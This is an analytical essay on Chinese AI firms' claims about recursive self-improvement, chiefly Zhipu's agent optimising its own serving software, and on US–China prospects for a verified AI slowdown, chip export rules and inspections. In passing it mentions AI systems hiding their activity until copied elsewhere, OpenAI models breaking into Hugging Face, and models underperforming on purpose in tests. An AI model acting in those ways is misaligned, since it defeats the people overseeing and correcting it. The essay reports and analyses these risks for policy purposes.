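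*当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts building itself"), a 2026 essay in the Economic Observer (经济观察报), sets a stricter test. A fully self-improving system has to find its own weaknesses, propose and make a change, pass an independent evaluation, and need less human help with every round. By this standard, the essay says, all the public cases are partial or weak. It proposes no extra restrictions for ordinary AI research assistants, a special license and continuous audits for systems that do most of the research, and a ban on developing full self-improvement unsupervised. The essay came out on 15 July, two days before Xi's speech at the World AI Conference, so at least some Chinese commentators were already treating self-improving AI as something to regulate in advance.

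### What Zhipu has built

Zhipu's best evidence is a project that Tang Jie, its founder and chief scientist, described on X on 17 September. The company wanted to run its model GLM-5.3-Flash for customers on more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips. The chips' software was immature, and engineers often had to guess how things worked because documentation was missing. Even so, the system was carrying all customer traffic two weeks after its first run, and the amount of text it could handle roughly tripled, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* (2026).

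An "Infra Agent" running on GLM-5.3 did some of the engineering. 第一财经's *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* (2026) says the agent did most of the work, but 爱范儿 writes that it analysed bottlenecks, proposed solutions and made part of the code changes, which could be a much smaller contribution.

The examples are fairly impressive either way. 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) describes three of them:

- Calculations drifted away from the correct values as texts got longer, because small rounding errors were piling up. The fix is now part of Flash Linear Attention, a public code library, so outsiders can inspect it.
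- Moving data between chips took up over 30% of the time, because one piece of code never released a lock and other work had to wait. The agent found this by following a chain of calls between two programming languages, and the overhead fell below 1%.
- One routine computed the same quantity four times. The agent rewrote it to run 1.71 times as fast, using patterns it had picked up from reading other people's code.

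Tang's main lesson was that the agent needed more specific feedback. When it got stuck, it could usually write the code but couldn't identify why performance had worsened. A report that the system has slowed by 20% doesn't show which layer is at fault or what to measure next, and a full test takes hours. Zhipu's engineers therefore built small, quick checks that the agent could run directly. These showed whether a calculation was right, where the time was going, and which option worked best under which conditions.

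The agent mainly wrote code and ran experiments. It also had some choice over which suspicion to test next, but only within a goal that people had set. Tang says that humans still define the goals, build the feedback environment and review every high-risk change. He writes that Zhipu remains far from recursive self-improvement, but that "the smallest loop already exists".

Even the word "loop" slightly overstates what happened, because GLM-5.3 improved the software that runs GLM-5.3-Flash without making either model more capable. Faster software makes each answer cheaper and frees chips for research, which should help with the next model, but engineers can remove each inefficiency only once. The 第一财经 report contains a better case for a loop. The checks used to test whether the agent had fixed a problem can also be used to grade a future model on the same problem, so each finished task can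 become training material for a successor. Zhipu hasn't reported how much this improves a model.

### What "fully self-training" means

Zhipu defined the phrase in a stock exchange announcement about a new fundraising round. According to 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*, the next generation of GLM will train in environments that the previous generation built. Under the plan, models will generate and filter their own training data, agents will turn real-world jobs into practice tasks and write the programs that check the answers, and the model will help optimise the systems that train and run it. The September project is an early part of that optimisation work.

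If it all worked, this would be a large step towards AI training its own successor. But the details Zhipu gives fall short of "fully". It says the data will no longer depend *entirely* on human labelling, and its quality controls include spot checks by people. The model will "assist" with the infrastructure and participate "gradually". Zhipu doesn't describe AI deciding whether to train a successor or judging by itself that the successor is good enough to release.

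Zhipu plans to spend 60% of the funds, about HK$23.5 billion, on recursive self-improvement, its next base model, and the chips and data centers for training models and serving customers. Some reports said the whole share would go to recursive self-improvement, but Zhipu would need much of it even if it weren't pursuing self-improvement. Investors can hold a company to what it says in a stock exchange filing, unlike a post on X, but a filing that asks for money is also written to persuade them to invest.

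Zhipu had described its position more soberly two weeks earlier, at its results call on 31 August. Its executive Liu Debing listed the stages of AI as chat, coding, agents, "co-work" and finally "Autonomous AI", whose Chinese name means self-evolving AI. In its results announcement, the company said it was still expanding from coding into agents and co-work, the two stages before Autonomous AI, according to 每经网's *智谱回应“只会后训练”质疑* (2026). Liu described co-work as requiring output good enough for a professional to review, so that stage still involves a human reviewer.

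*China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang has since identified recursive self-improvement as a critical path to AGI and said it could create new risks for human oversight. Tang places self-improvement before human-level AI, whereas in I. J. Good's account it comes mainly afterwards, once a machine has surpassed people. On Tang's ordering, a company can work hard on self-improvement and still see human-level AI as its goal.

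### Tencent's long game

Yao's phrase "very plain idea" could mean that self-improvement is obvious, or that people make too much of it. Either reading is very different in tone from the *Qiushi* article. In his longer remarks from June, Yao leans towards patience.

Yao worked at OpenAI before he joined Tencent. At a company conference on 5 June, an executive asked him whether Tencent was slow at AI. He answered that many people in Silicon Valley expect AI to take everyone's job in two years, so they want to make money until then and retire. But he said "this will be a long game", and compared AI today to personal computers in the 1970s. He also expected AI to branch out in many directions, and said it would be bleak if every company copied the same path from pre-training to coding agents. 夕小瑶科技说's *姚顺雨答：腾讯AI真的慢了吗？* (2026) gives his answer in full.

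He wants to build a long-term AGI organisation in China, with one part for basic model training, one for products and one for exploring new research methods, as 财经网's *腾讯首席AI科学家姚顺雨：AI将走向多元而非单一路径* (2026) reports. But he argues that AI methods are now mature and that the hard part is finding good problems for them. The advantage would then go to whoever has the best information about users and businesses, and Tencent has a lot of it. He also thinks that relatively small models that can match large ones may be worth more in China today.

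Someone who expected a fast intelligence explosion would give different advice, because a company with excellent user data but last year's methods would be in trouble if AI were about to transform AI research. Yao may well believe, as most engineers probably do by now, that AI will eventually help build better AI, without thinking that this changes what Tencent should do next year.

### OpenAI's measured case

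Zhipu describes three fixes that worked but not how many attempts failed, so it gives no success rate. OpenAI published a better measure on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

The averages combine very different success rates. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models, which is close to the work Zhipu's agent did. Zhipu's success at similar work doesn't mean it is ahead, because its engineers built special checks for the agent and reviewed the risky changes, while OpenAI counted only work done unaided. Zhipu also chose successes to write about. OpenAI's number is also affected by selection, because researchers decide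 which tasks to hand over and probably keep the ones they expect an agent to fail at.

These figures also show that an AI that can write code and run experiments can still be far from training a successor. Suppose a small research project needs ten such tasks in a row, each with a 46% chance of success, and one failure ruins the result. The project would succeed about once in 2,400 attempts, or about 35% of the time if each task had a 90% chance. Real agents can notice errors and try again, so the true odds are better, but the example shows why people still have to step in so often, and why that need could fall quickly if the success rate per task kept rising.

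| Company | Shown so far | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Writing code and running experiments on one large project, with human review | A next model that trains in environments built by the previous one |
| Tencent | No stage claimed in Yao's remarks | A long-term AGI organisation |
| Alibaba | No stage claimed in the 2025 speech | AI that upgrades its own training and surpasses humans |
| OpenAI | Writing code and running experiments, with 46% success on tasks of two to four hours | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 |

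OpenAI's aim includes choosing experiments, since that is much of what a researcher does. So Zhipu and OpenAI seem to be working on the same stages, and the clearest difference is how much each has measured. Qu Ao, a former member of ByteDance's Seed research team, would probably call both efforts "local loops". In an interview for 凤凰网's *AI巨头集体踩“刹车”，但距离真正的RSI还很遥远* (2026), he says AI can now work on one task for a long time, repeatedly reading, changing and running code. He says this has turned self-improvement into an engineering problem, but he still thinks the term is a gimmick for now.

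### AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled

Thibodeau's impression is that Chinese AI companies are AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled. To test this, we need to know what a company would do differently under each belief, because executives can say almost anything about the distant future without consequences.

In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) concludes that Chinese policymakers really do believe in the danger of climate change, because energy security doesn't explain China's enormous effort to move away from coal. China imports so much oil and gas that energy security alone could explain its interest in clean energy, but it has plenty of coal. Similar evidence that an AI company expects superintelligence would be a costly decision that makes little sense otherwise.

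A company that expects AGI will accept years of losses to build general-purpose models, and will automate its own engineering as soon as it can. Zhipu clearly fits this description. It spent 2.13 billion yuan on research in the first half of 2026, more than twice its revenue, and lost 2.07 billion. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) reports that Tang wrote to employees in July about an AGI research plan named "Touch High". *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Ben Jiang, 2026) describes this as putting AGI ahead of quick profits.

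Belief in superintelligence should change other decisions. A company that expected and feared it would decide in advance which parts of AI research only people should do, and who could halt an automated project. It would spend heavily on ways to check systems that are smarter than whoever is checking them. It would also hesitate to publish its strongest models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because it couldn't take them back once others had copies.

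A company that expected superintelligence but didn't fear it might sacrifice its current products to get there first, or keep its best methods secret, because a lead of a few months could be decisive. Thibodeau's label covers both this company and one that fears superintelligence, though the two would disagree in most arguments about safety.

He suspects that the missing belief shapes how Chinese companies think about risk. I think he is right, because loss of control becomes a serious worry only if AI can outwit the people who are supposed to stop it. Police, security software and welfare policy can deal with much of the crime and unemployment that human-level AI might cause.

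The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes how Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by cutting its power, shutting down the internet and detaining the people responsible. This is a decent plan for an AI that is roughly as clever as a person and runs in one Chinese data center, but a much worse one for a system that can hide what it is doing until it has copies elsewhere. It also fits poorly with the Chinese practice of publishing model weights, since officials can't shut down computers in other countries.

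Tang defends that habit. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, reports his argument that AI security comes from openness rather than barriers. Tang made it as Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to China's best open models. He has some evidence at today's level of AI ability, since Zhipu and several Chinese security teams have used the company's models to find 2,436 software flaws in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. If defenders and attackers have the same model, defenders can at least look for flaws first, but this doesn't help much if the model itself is the attacker.

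Tang's November comment about human oversight doesn't fit this thesis well, though. A founder raising money for self-improving AI has little reason to bring up the oversight problem unless he takes it at least somewhat seriously. Thibodeau himself adds that the range of acceptable opinion can change quickly, as it has to some extent in the West. Superintelligence is already a topic in the Chinese business press. In August, Yicai Global's opinion piece *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* said that the world's leading laboratories were shifting their focus from AGI to superintelligence, but that many obstacles lay between the two.

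### Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot

Alibaba is the strongest evidence against Thibodeau's view. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a speech called "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence" at the company's cloud conference in Hangzhou. He treated AGI as a certainty but only the beginning, and called superintelligence the ultimate goal. In his roadmap, AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. In that last stage it would build its own training infrastructure, improve its data and upgrade the design of its models. The roadmap includes every step of recursive self-improvement, in the order Good described.

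Alibaba has been saying for over a year that superintelligence is coming. If that counts as being ASI-pilled, the thesis is wrong about one of China's largest AI companies. Wu did not sound worried. He expected superintelligence to produce super-scientists who would cure diseases and discover new materials.

Alibaba's decisions are less clear evidence. It has committed at least 380 billion yuan over three years to cloud and AI infrastructure, and Wu said in the speech that it would add more. But it announced the 380 billion in February, seven months before the roadmap, and as a seller of cloud computing it would want more data centers even if it expected only a boom in chatbots and office agents. Wu also predicted in the speech that large models would become the next operating system and AI clouds the next computer, a normal prediction for a company that owns an AI cloud. Chan's test requires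 a cost that ordinary business interest can't explain, and this spending doesn't meet it.

Alibaba's strategy therefore fits the thesis better than its rhetoric does. That defence isn't very satisfying, because the same doubt applies to American companies. OpenAI also sells AI, and would want more computing power even if superintelligence were never built. But OpenAI has published a target date for an automated researcher and measures its progress towards that goal, whereas Wu's roadmap had no dates for its stages.

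DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, are both plainly serious about building AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese business publication in 2024 that AGI was the company's destination, and it put research ahead of products for most of its early life. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has also presented AGI as his company's aim. Neither company appears to have published a roadmap like Wu's. Both have released their best-known models with open weights, which suggests that they didn't expect those models to be dangerous in anyone's hands, although a smaller company also has good commercial reasons to give its models away. Both have said too little about superintelligence for anyone to be confident of their views, and their silence is only weak evidence that they don't believe in it.

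### The Chinese sceptics

Many Chinese commentators think the companies are exaggerating. In 钛媒体's interview *RSI概念过热，一线学者：有炒作成分* ("The RSI concept is overheating"), a researcher introduced as someone who isn't panicking says there is some hype in the boom. The same site's *RSI来了，AGI还远吗？* ("RSI is here, is AGI still far off?") reported that by early December self-improvement was becoming fashionable among AI start-ups and was also the most disputed of the year's buzzwords.

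虎嗅's explainer is skeptical of companies' warnings about AI as well as their promises. It points out that only the largest companies can afford expensive safety reviews, so calling for them protects those companies from competition. These companies also say that stronger AI is needed to defend against dangerous AI, which makes every danger a reason to raise more money. Nvidia's chief executive, who rejects the choice between safety and innovation, has a commercial interest in selling chips. Even if all of this is true, AI could still be dangerous, since a company can profit from an accurate warning. Zhipu deserves the same suspicion as the American companies, because it explained its own plans for self-improvement in a request for HK$39 billion.

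#### Jiang Yuhao on the new name

The policy scholar Jiang Yuhao objects that Trump's rebranding of AI as "super intelligence" does nothing to solve three problems that stop AI from making the economy more productive. ChinaTechNews summarises his argument, from the journal Cultural Aspect, in *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'*.

The first is that companies have spent enormous sums on AI, but the gains have gone mostly to software developers and data center operators. The second is named after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that people know more than they can say. An experienced machinist may hear that a lathe is about to fail but be unable to explain how. Jiang thinks that AI can handle only knowledge that people can write down, such as the contents of a document or a meeting, and so can't take over complex physical work. Finally, he argues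 that a few very large companies steer research towards replacing and monitoring workers rather than helping them do their jobs better. He proposes open models, public computing facilities and tools designed for workers, and cites China's "AI Plus" programme as an example of applying AI in particular trades.

He is right that a new name on an agency's website doesn't make factories produce more. His point about unspoken knowledge is also a fair explanation of why AI has moved faster in software than on factory floors, and Tang's experience supports it. Zhipu's agent did well once engineers had built quick, objective checks, and such checks would be much harder to build for what a machinist judges by ear.

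But Jiang's description of current AI as good for repetitive, easily described tasks is out of date. The agent found out why Zhipu's data transfers were slow, which nobody had written down. Jiang's argument is also weaker against self-improvement than against AI in general. AI research is done mostly in code, and computers can measure the results, so it is among the easier kinds of work to automate. AI could get much better at research while factories saw little benefit, at least for a while.

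#### Di Dongsheng on the search for a god

Di Dongsheng, an international relations scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, attacks the goal of superintelligence itself. In his September 2025 essay *China's AI Strategy*, he compares the American approach to a Daoist quest for immortality. Americans believe, he writes, that a large model will one day suddenly reach enlightenment and become god-like. He likens Chinese companies to a skilled craftsman who keeps getting better at particular jobs in mines, ports and hospitals. In his view, they earn money from customers along the way, while American companies depend on telling investors a good story.

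The contrast has some basis. Froman reports in *China, the United States, and the AI Race* that Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in American factories, and questions whether the two countries are running the same race. But Di already had to name DeepSeek as an exception, and Wu gave his superintelligence speech the same month the essay came out. Zhipu's plans have since weakened the contrast further. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, who introduces the English translation, adds that Xi's faith in AI as a cure for China's problems is "no less messianic", and that China may have its own bubble.

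Di's technical argument is that AI may follow a curve that keeps getting closer to the "singularity" without ever reaching it. This is possible. Such a curve has a ceiling, unlike the slow growth in the last section's model, where ability rises without limit even when *r* is below 1. But Di doesn't explain why the ceiling should be near human ability, and if it were far above, we would get superintelligence anyway. His evidence at the time included companies that had become less efficient after using AI to write code. A year later Qu, no enthusiast for the hype, said there was basically no code left that people couldn't get from AI by prompting.

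Di also predicted that the American bubble would burst once investors realised that the singularity wasn't coming. Technology shares did fall in September 2026, and the Philadelphia index of chip companies briefly lost nearly 6%, but 凤凰网 attributes the fall to investors' fear that Anthropic and OpenAI would buy fewer chips, after the two companies talked about slowing down because AI was becoming too dangerous.

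Di still thinks AI's effects will be at least as profound as those of the Industrial Revolution. He expects it to destroy jobs without creating many new ones, make employment a privilege, and divide humanity into people who control AI and people controlled by it. Di illustrates Thibodeau's thesis better than Alibaba does, because he takes seriously nearly everything that human-level AI might do to society but regards superintelligence as a religious idea.

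## Whether these statements make a joint US–Chinese slowdown more likely

The autumn's statements make a joint slowdown a little more likely, mainly because both governments have now said publicly that they want to discuss AI risks with each other. Neither has proposed slowing down, though. On the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a new American rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centers abroad.

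Thompson keeps hearing the argument that America must slow AI down before it escapes control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. The conclusion follows from the two claims about China, and the claim about danger explains why it would matter.

### Must America slow down?

The best support comes from people who build the technology. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that in September Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic and Sam Altman scaled back development at OpenAI. A senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" over the next decade at 10%. Spread evenly over the decade, that is about 1% a year, far more than any regulator would tolerate from a nuclear power station.

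Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, doubts that AI could suddenly advance out of reach. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he argues that even an extremely intelligent system has to run experiments to learn anything new about the world, and experiments take time. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment tells Thompson that Americans fit every incident into a story about approaching AGI, while China's leaders look at new evidence without assuming that AGI is near.

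Graylin's point is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence will arrive within days of human-level AI. It is less reassuring about control, because OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face without any new science. Sheehan adds that the people worried about safety may still be right. Someone who puts the risk at even a tenth of the Anthropic researcher's figure has reason to want some slowing, though that estimate alone doesn't determine how much.

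### Must it wait for China?

RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, has described the race to AGI as a possible prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both defect than if both cooperate. Sheehan thinks the dynamic is real.

In a made-up example, the US and China each score 3 points if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each country scores one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1 point instead of 3.

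In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) eventually adds shared risks such as misuse and misalignment to games of this kind, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. To illustrate with the made-up scores, suppose each country would lose 20 points in a disaster, and the probability of a disaster is 10% if one country races and 12% if both do. If one races, each country loses 2 points on average, including the one that was being careful. If both race, each loses 2.4.

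| America's score | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| No shared danger: America slows | 3 | 0 |
| No shared danger: America races | 4 | 1 |
| Shared danger: America slows | 3 | −2 |
| Shared danger: America races | 2 | −1.4 |

If the game includes the danger of superintelligence, America should slow down if it expects China to slow down, and race if it expects China to race. The problem is then one of trust, and reassurance about the other side's plans could be enough for both countries to slow down, though it is useless in the original game, which leaves the danger out.

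Which game the two countries are in depends on how the danger of superintelligence compares with the benefit of getting it first. Scott Bessent has said that if America loses AI to China, it's all over, because a Chinese superintelligence could disable American cyber and nuclear capabilities. On that view, a country that races alone gets far more than 4 points. Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would bring such a "decisive strategic advantage", and says nuclear security specialists have trouble accepting the idea. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns that winning the AI race doesn't guarantee any economic, social or military benefit. If the skeptics are right, even a fairly modest danger would make mutual restraint worthwhile.

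"Can't" is also too strong, because a country with a lead can slow down somewhat and still stay ahead. The 2025 Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that America had ten times China's computing power, giving it a lead of one or two years. The safety rules then under discussion would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model, which would reduce America's advantage from ten times to about 9.8 times.

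This is a convincing answer to people who oppose testing and disclosure rules on the grounds that China would win. It is less convincing for a pause, because a country that is a year ahead can stop for at most a year before its rival catches up, and Graylin thinks Chinese models are now only a few months behind. Amodei and Altman did slow down without waiting for China, but Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. So the premise is false for a short or shallow slowdown and probably true for a long one.

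### Would China refuse?

Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, thinks Beijing doesn't intend to slow its own AI progress because of American fears. He says Beijing takes many dangers of AI more seriously than Washington does, and has even pressed employers to slow job losses. But runaway self-improvement doesn't appear imminent in China, so Chinese officials regard it as America's problem, and think the US is free to slow down if it fears what it is building. Xi's line that AI should run both fast and steadily makes a different position unlikely.

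Graylin calls the claim that China won't slow down "complete BS". He says China regulates AI more heavily than America or even Europe. Its internet regulator has checked 700 or 800 models before their release, and AI labs are liable for harm they cause. But he also says these rules haven't slowed Chinese developers much. The rules are therefore weak evidence that Beijing would accept a real slowdown, though they do suggest it could enforce a limit on its own companies if it wanted one.

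A better objection is that China's speed depends partly on America's. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers that can borrow American work on alignment and security. They also use distillation, training their own models on answers from more capable American ones. American companies have become better at preventing this, which is one reason Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, is late, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If American labs stopped releasing stronger models, Chinese labs would have less to copy and would probably slow down too, though nobody knows by how much.

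The premise also describes what China does while America races. No American offer of a mutual slowdown has become public, and Trump has promised that there will be no brakes. In the game with shared danger, China could be racing because it expects America to race, and still be willing to slow down if America did too.

### What each statement would cost to abandon

A statement is better evidence of future behavior if going back on it would hurt whoever made it. The four main kinds of statement from the autumn differ a lot in this way.

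| Statement | Cost of abandoning it | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's "too super" remark | Almost none | What he thinks an audience will like |
| The *Qiushi* article | Low, unless senior officials wrote it | What Party members can safely say |
| Zhipu's fundraising announcement | Moderate | Where the company expects to spend money |
| Xi's request in the Chinese readout | Highest of the four | What Xi is willing to have quoted back at him |

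Trump could drop the pun without breaking a promise. The Party could drop the *Qiushi* warning almost as easily. Zhipu would find it harder to change its plans, because it would have to explain to investors why it wasn't spending their money as announced.

The readout ranks only slightly above Zhipu's announcement. Xi would lose face if he openly gave up the principle that AI must stay under human control, but the principle is so broad that he may never need to. The September text on the AI dialogue and incident channel, which both governments published, is harder to evade.

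The two statements with the most at stake for their speakers don't make a slowdown much more likely. Zhipu has committed itself to *faster* self-improvement, and Xi's principle doesn't require anyone to stop. The *Qiushi* article could make a slowdown either more or less likely. A Chinese leader who came to believe in an intelligence explosion should expect both more danger and more to gain from AI. He would have more reason to want a joint limit, but also to fear that America would get there first.

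The statements may mainly affect what officials can propose. A Chinese diplomat who wanted to raise loss of control with the Americans could now cite both Xi and the Party's theory journal, and an American diplomat could cite Trump's promise of joint guardrails. This helps because officials in both governments need backing from their leaders, but it is still far from a proposal.

### The November chip rule

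The chip rule is stronger evidence of American intentions than any of these statements, because it may reduce American suppliers' sales and it angered Beijing two days before a summit.

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a supplier now needs a license to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. Before the rule, Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips abroad that they couldn't import.

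"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. A Japanese data center could rent 500 H100s to Chinese customers without reaching it, but not 1,000. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips between linked data centers, because the rule counts their combined performance.

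The rule also requires licenses to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American-owned users. Data centers that already provide Chinese companies with significant computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

Chinese companies expect the new restrictions to slow them down. Moonshot thinks the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times. Zhipu had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but one of these people said the restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* is even more pessimistic.

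The damage may not last, because Chinese labs are used to working around shortages, and this one gives them another reason to buy Chinese chips. On 23 November, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Zhipu says it matches models three or four times its size. Graylin mentions a Chinese food delivery company that trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on 50,000 Huawei chips.

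Beijing responded to the rule on 17 November. The foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" that ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked to return to consultation. In October, the ministry had also protested American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). On 19 November, Xi nonetheless asked Trump for coordination on AI safety.

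The rule could help an agreement in two ways. If it slows Chinese labs, the US could slow down alone for longer before they catch up. It also gives Trump something to trade for limits on development, such as licenses for Chinese companies to use data centers that both governments monitor. He could offer this when he meets Xi in Miami, which they expect to do before public comment on the rule closes on 19 January.

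But the rule could just as easily hinder a joint slowdown. Chinese officials already accuse Washington of holding back their high-tech industries, and they may suspect that an American proposal for a joint cap has the same purpose. They would have some evidence, since the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent, who runs the Treasury, evidently sees no conflict between talking to China about AI and cutting off its chips.

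### What a verifiable slowdown would require

Suppose the two countries agreed to ban training runs of more than 10^26 operations, a threshold some laws already use to identify frontier models. A data center at the chip rule's limit, using its chips at 40% of their top speed, would need more than five years to reach that threshold. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on much larger sites, provided they could tell when small ones were being used together for a single run.

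The threshold would have to fall over time, because better methods achieve the same ability with less computing. Graylin says a change to an algorithm can bring a five- or tenfold gain. If he is right, a few such changes would let companies build far more capable models without breaking the agreement. The governments could try to limit ability directly instead, but they would have to agree on tests and on what to do about a model that underperformed on purpose.

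The two countries would also have to decide whether to let China catch up. A complete halt would leave America ahead, while a common ceiling above both countries' current models would let Chinese labs close the gap. *AI 2040*, a plan by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues to delay superintelligence until 2040, takes the second approach. It would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world reach the frontier. Beijing would find this more attractive than a halt, but Trump would be much harder to persuade.

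To monitor computing power, each government would need to know roughly how many advanced chips the other has and where they are. Astral Codex Ten favors tags that let governments track a chip's location, which would help with a future pause and with catching smugglers. But tags on Nvidia chips wouldn't help anyone count or locate Huawei's. The chip rule may make monitoring harder, because it pushes Chinese companies out of foreign data centers, where American officials can ask the operator about its customers, and towards Chinese chips at home, where they can't.

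Inspectors would then have to visit the declared sites and check what the chips were doing. This would be difficult because the same chips can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, and companies won't want foreigners near their models or methods. Each side would also worry about data centers that the other hadn't declared.

Some strategists would rely on threats instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of sabotage by rivals deters any country from making a bid for AI dominance. *AI 2040* combines its agreement with a similar threat to computing hardware. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to great powers threatening to attack each other over AI, and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Threats would still require monitoring,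 because a government that can't tell what its rival is building doesn't know when to carry out its threat and may do so by mistake.

Neither government appears to have publicly discussed a shared limit on development, joint monitoring of chips or inspections. America's chip rule has a threshold and some monitoring, but only for customers from China and other restricted countries. China checks its own companies' models before release, by its own standards. The military understanding is much simpler, yet Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. The AI dialogue is broad enough to include verification.

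### RAND's case for keeping options open

A 2026 RAND strategy paper recommends that America prepare for several outcomes instead of choosing now between racing and slowing down. RAND calls this plan "Freedom of Action", and Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) summarizes it in his newsletter, *Import AI 473*.

RAND lists seven possible strategies. Under "Moratorium", America would pursue a verifiable global halt above set thresholds, and under "Co-Development" it would build safe superintelligence in a consortium that included China. Under "Deterrence", America would halt its own frontier development and use its full national power to prevent foreign programs, or destroy them if necessary. Under "Dominance", it would lead and suppress everyone else, while "Acceleration" would leave safety to markets and competition. "Preparedness" relies on voluntary commitments and incident reporting, and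 "Continuity of Society" relies on hardened settlements in case everything else fails.

The right choice depends on five unknowns that RAND identifies. Three closely match the race argument: how close the danger is, whether one country could gain a decisive advantage, and whether people can cooperate to restrain AI. The other two are whether humans and AI can coexist stably and whether governments could suppress AI programs by controlling technology. The chip rule partly tests the last of these. If Chinese labs keep up without American chips, strategies that depend on suppression become much less plausible.

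In the meantime, RAND recommends that America invest in AI safety, track computing power at home and abroad, develop technology to verify agreements, and write emergency plans. This is sensible because verification tools could take years to build and would be useful even if talks with China failed. An American president who wanted a joint slowdown in 2028 would be in a far better position if engineers had started building these tools in 2026.

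The weakness of RAND's plan is that a few years of preparation could use up the time in which a slowdown would have helped, if AI systems are about to take over AI research. The government would also have to pay for the plan, and Clark thinks current American strategy is mostly "Acceleration", with nothing going to proactive safety measures. His employer would benefit from some of the policies he likes, but the autumn's record largely supports him. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also writing for RAND, are less interested in a slowdown. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they want America to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying either to win the race or to restrict its pace.

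### Closer together, in different races, or still competing

The case that the two sides are moving closer is that a few months earlier they had no AI dialogue under Trump. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) appeared before any of this became public, and its full title adds "Don't count them out either". Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Her view fits what happened next, when the governments agreed on things that required little sacrifice from them.

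Others think the two countries are running different races, and Rapley compares America's to a sprint and China's to a marathon. Graylin says Beijing wants AI in about 70% of industry within four or five years and 90% within nine or ten. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* likewise contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. If they are right, a cap on the largest training runs would hold China back less than it would America, because a factory can use a model that is a year old. Beijing might then accept a cap because it would give up little, or it might see no reason to give up anything to solve an American problem.

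This account fits the Chinese government better than Chinese companies. Thompson reports that leaked remarks to investors in May showed DeepSeek's founder still devoted to building AGI. Chorzempa thinks Chinese firms are more serious about self-improving AI than most people believe. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab warns that each country imagines a future for AI based on what it already has, chips in America and manufacturing in China. Each country may fail to recognize what the other is building.

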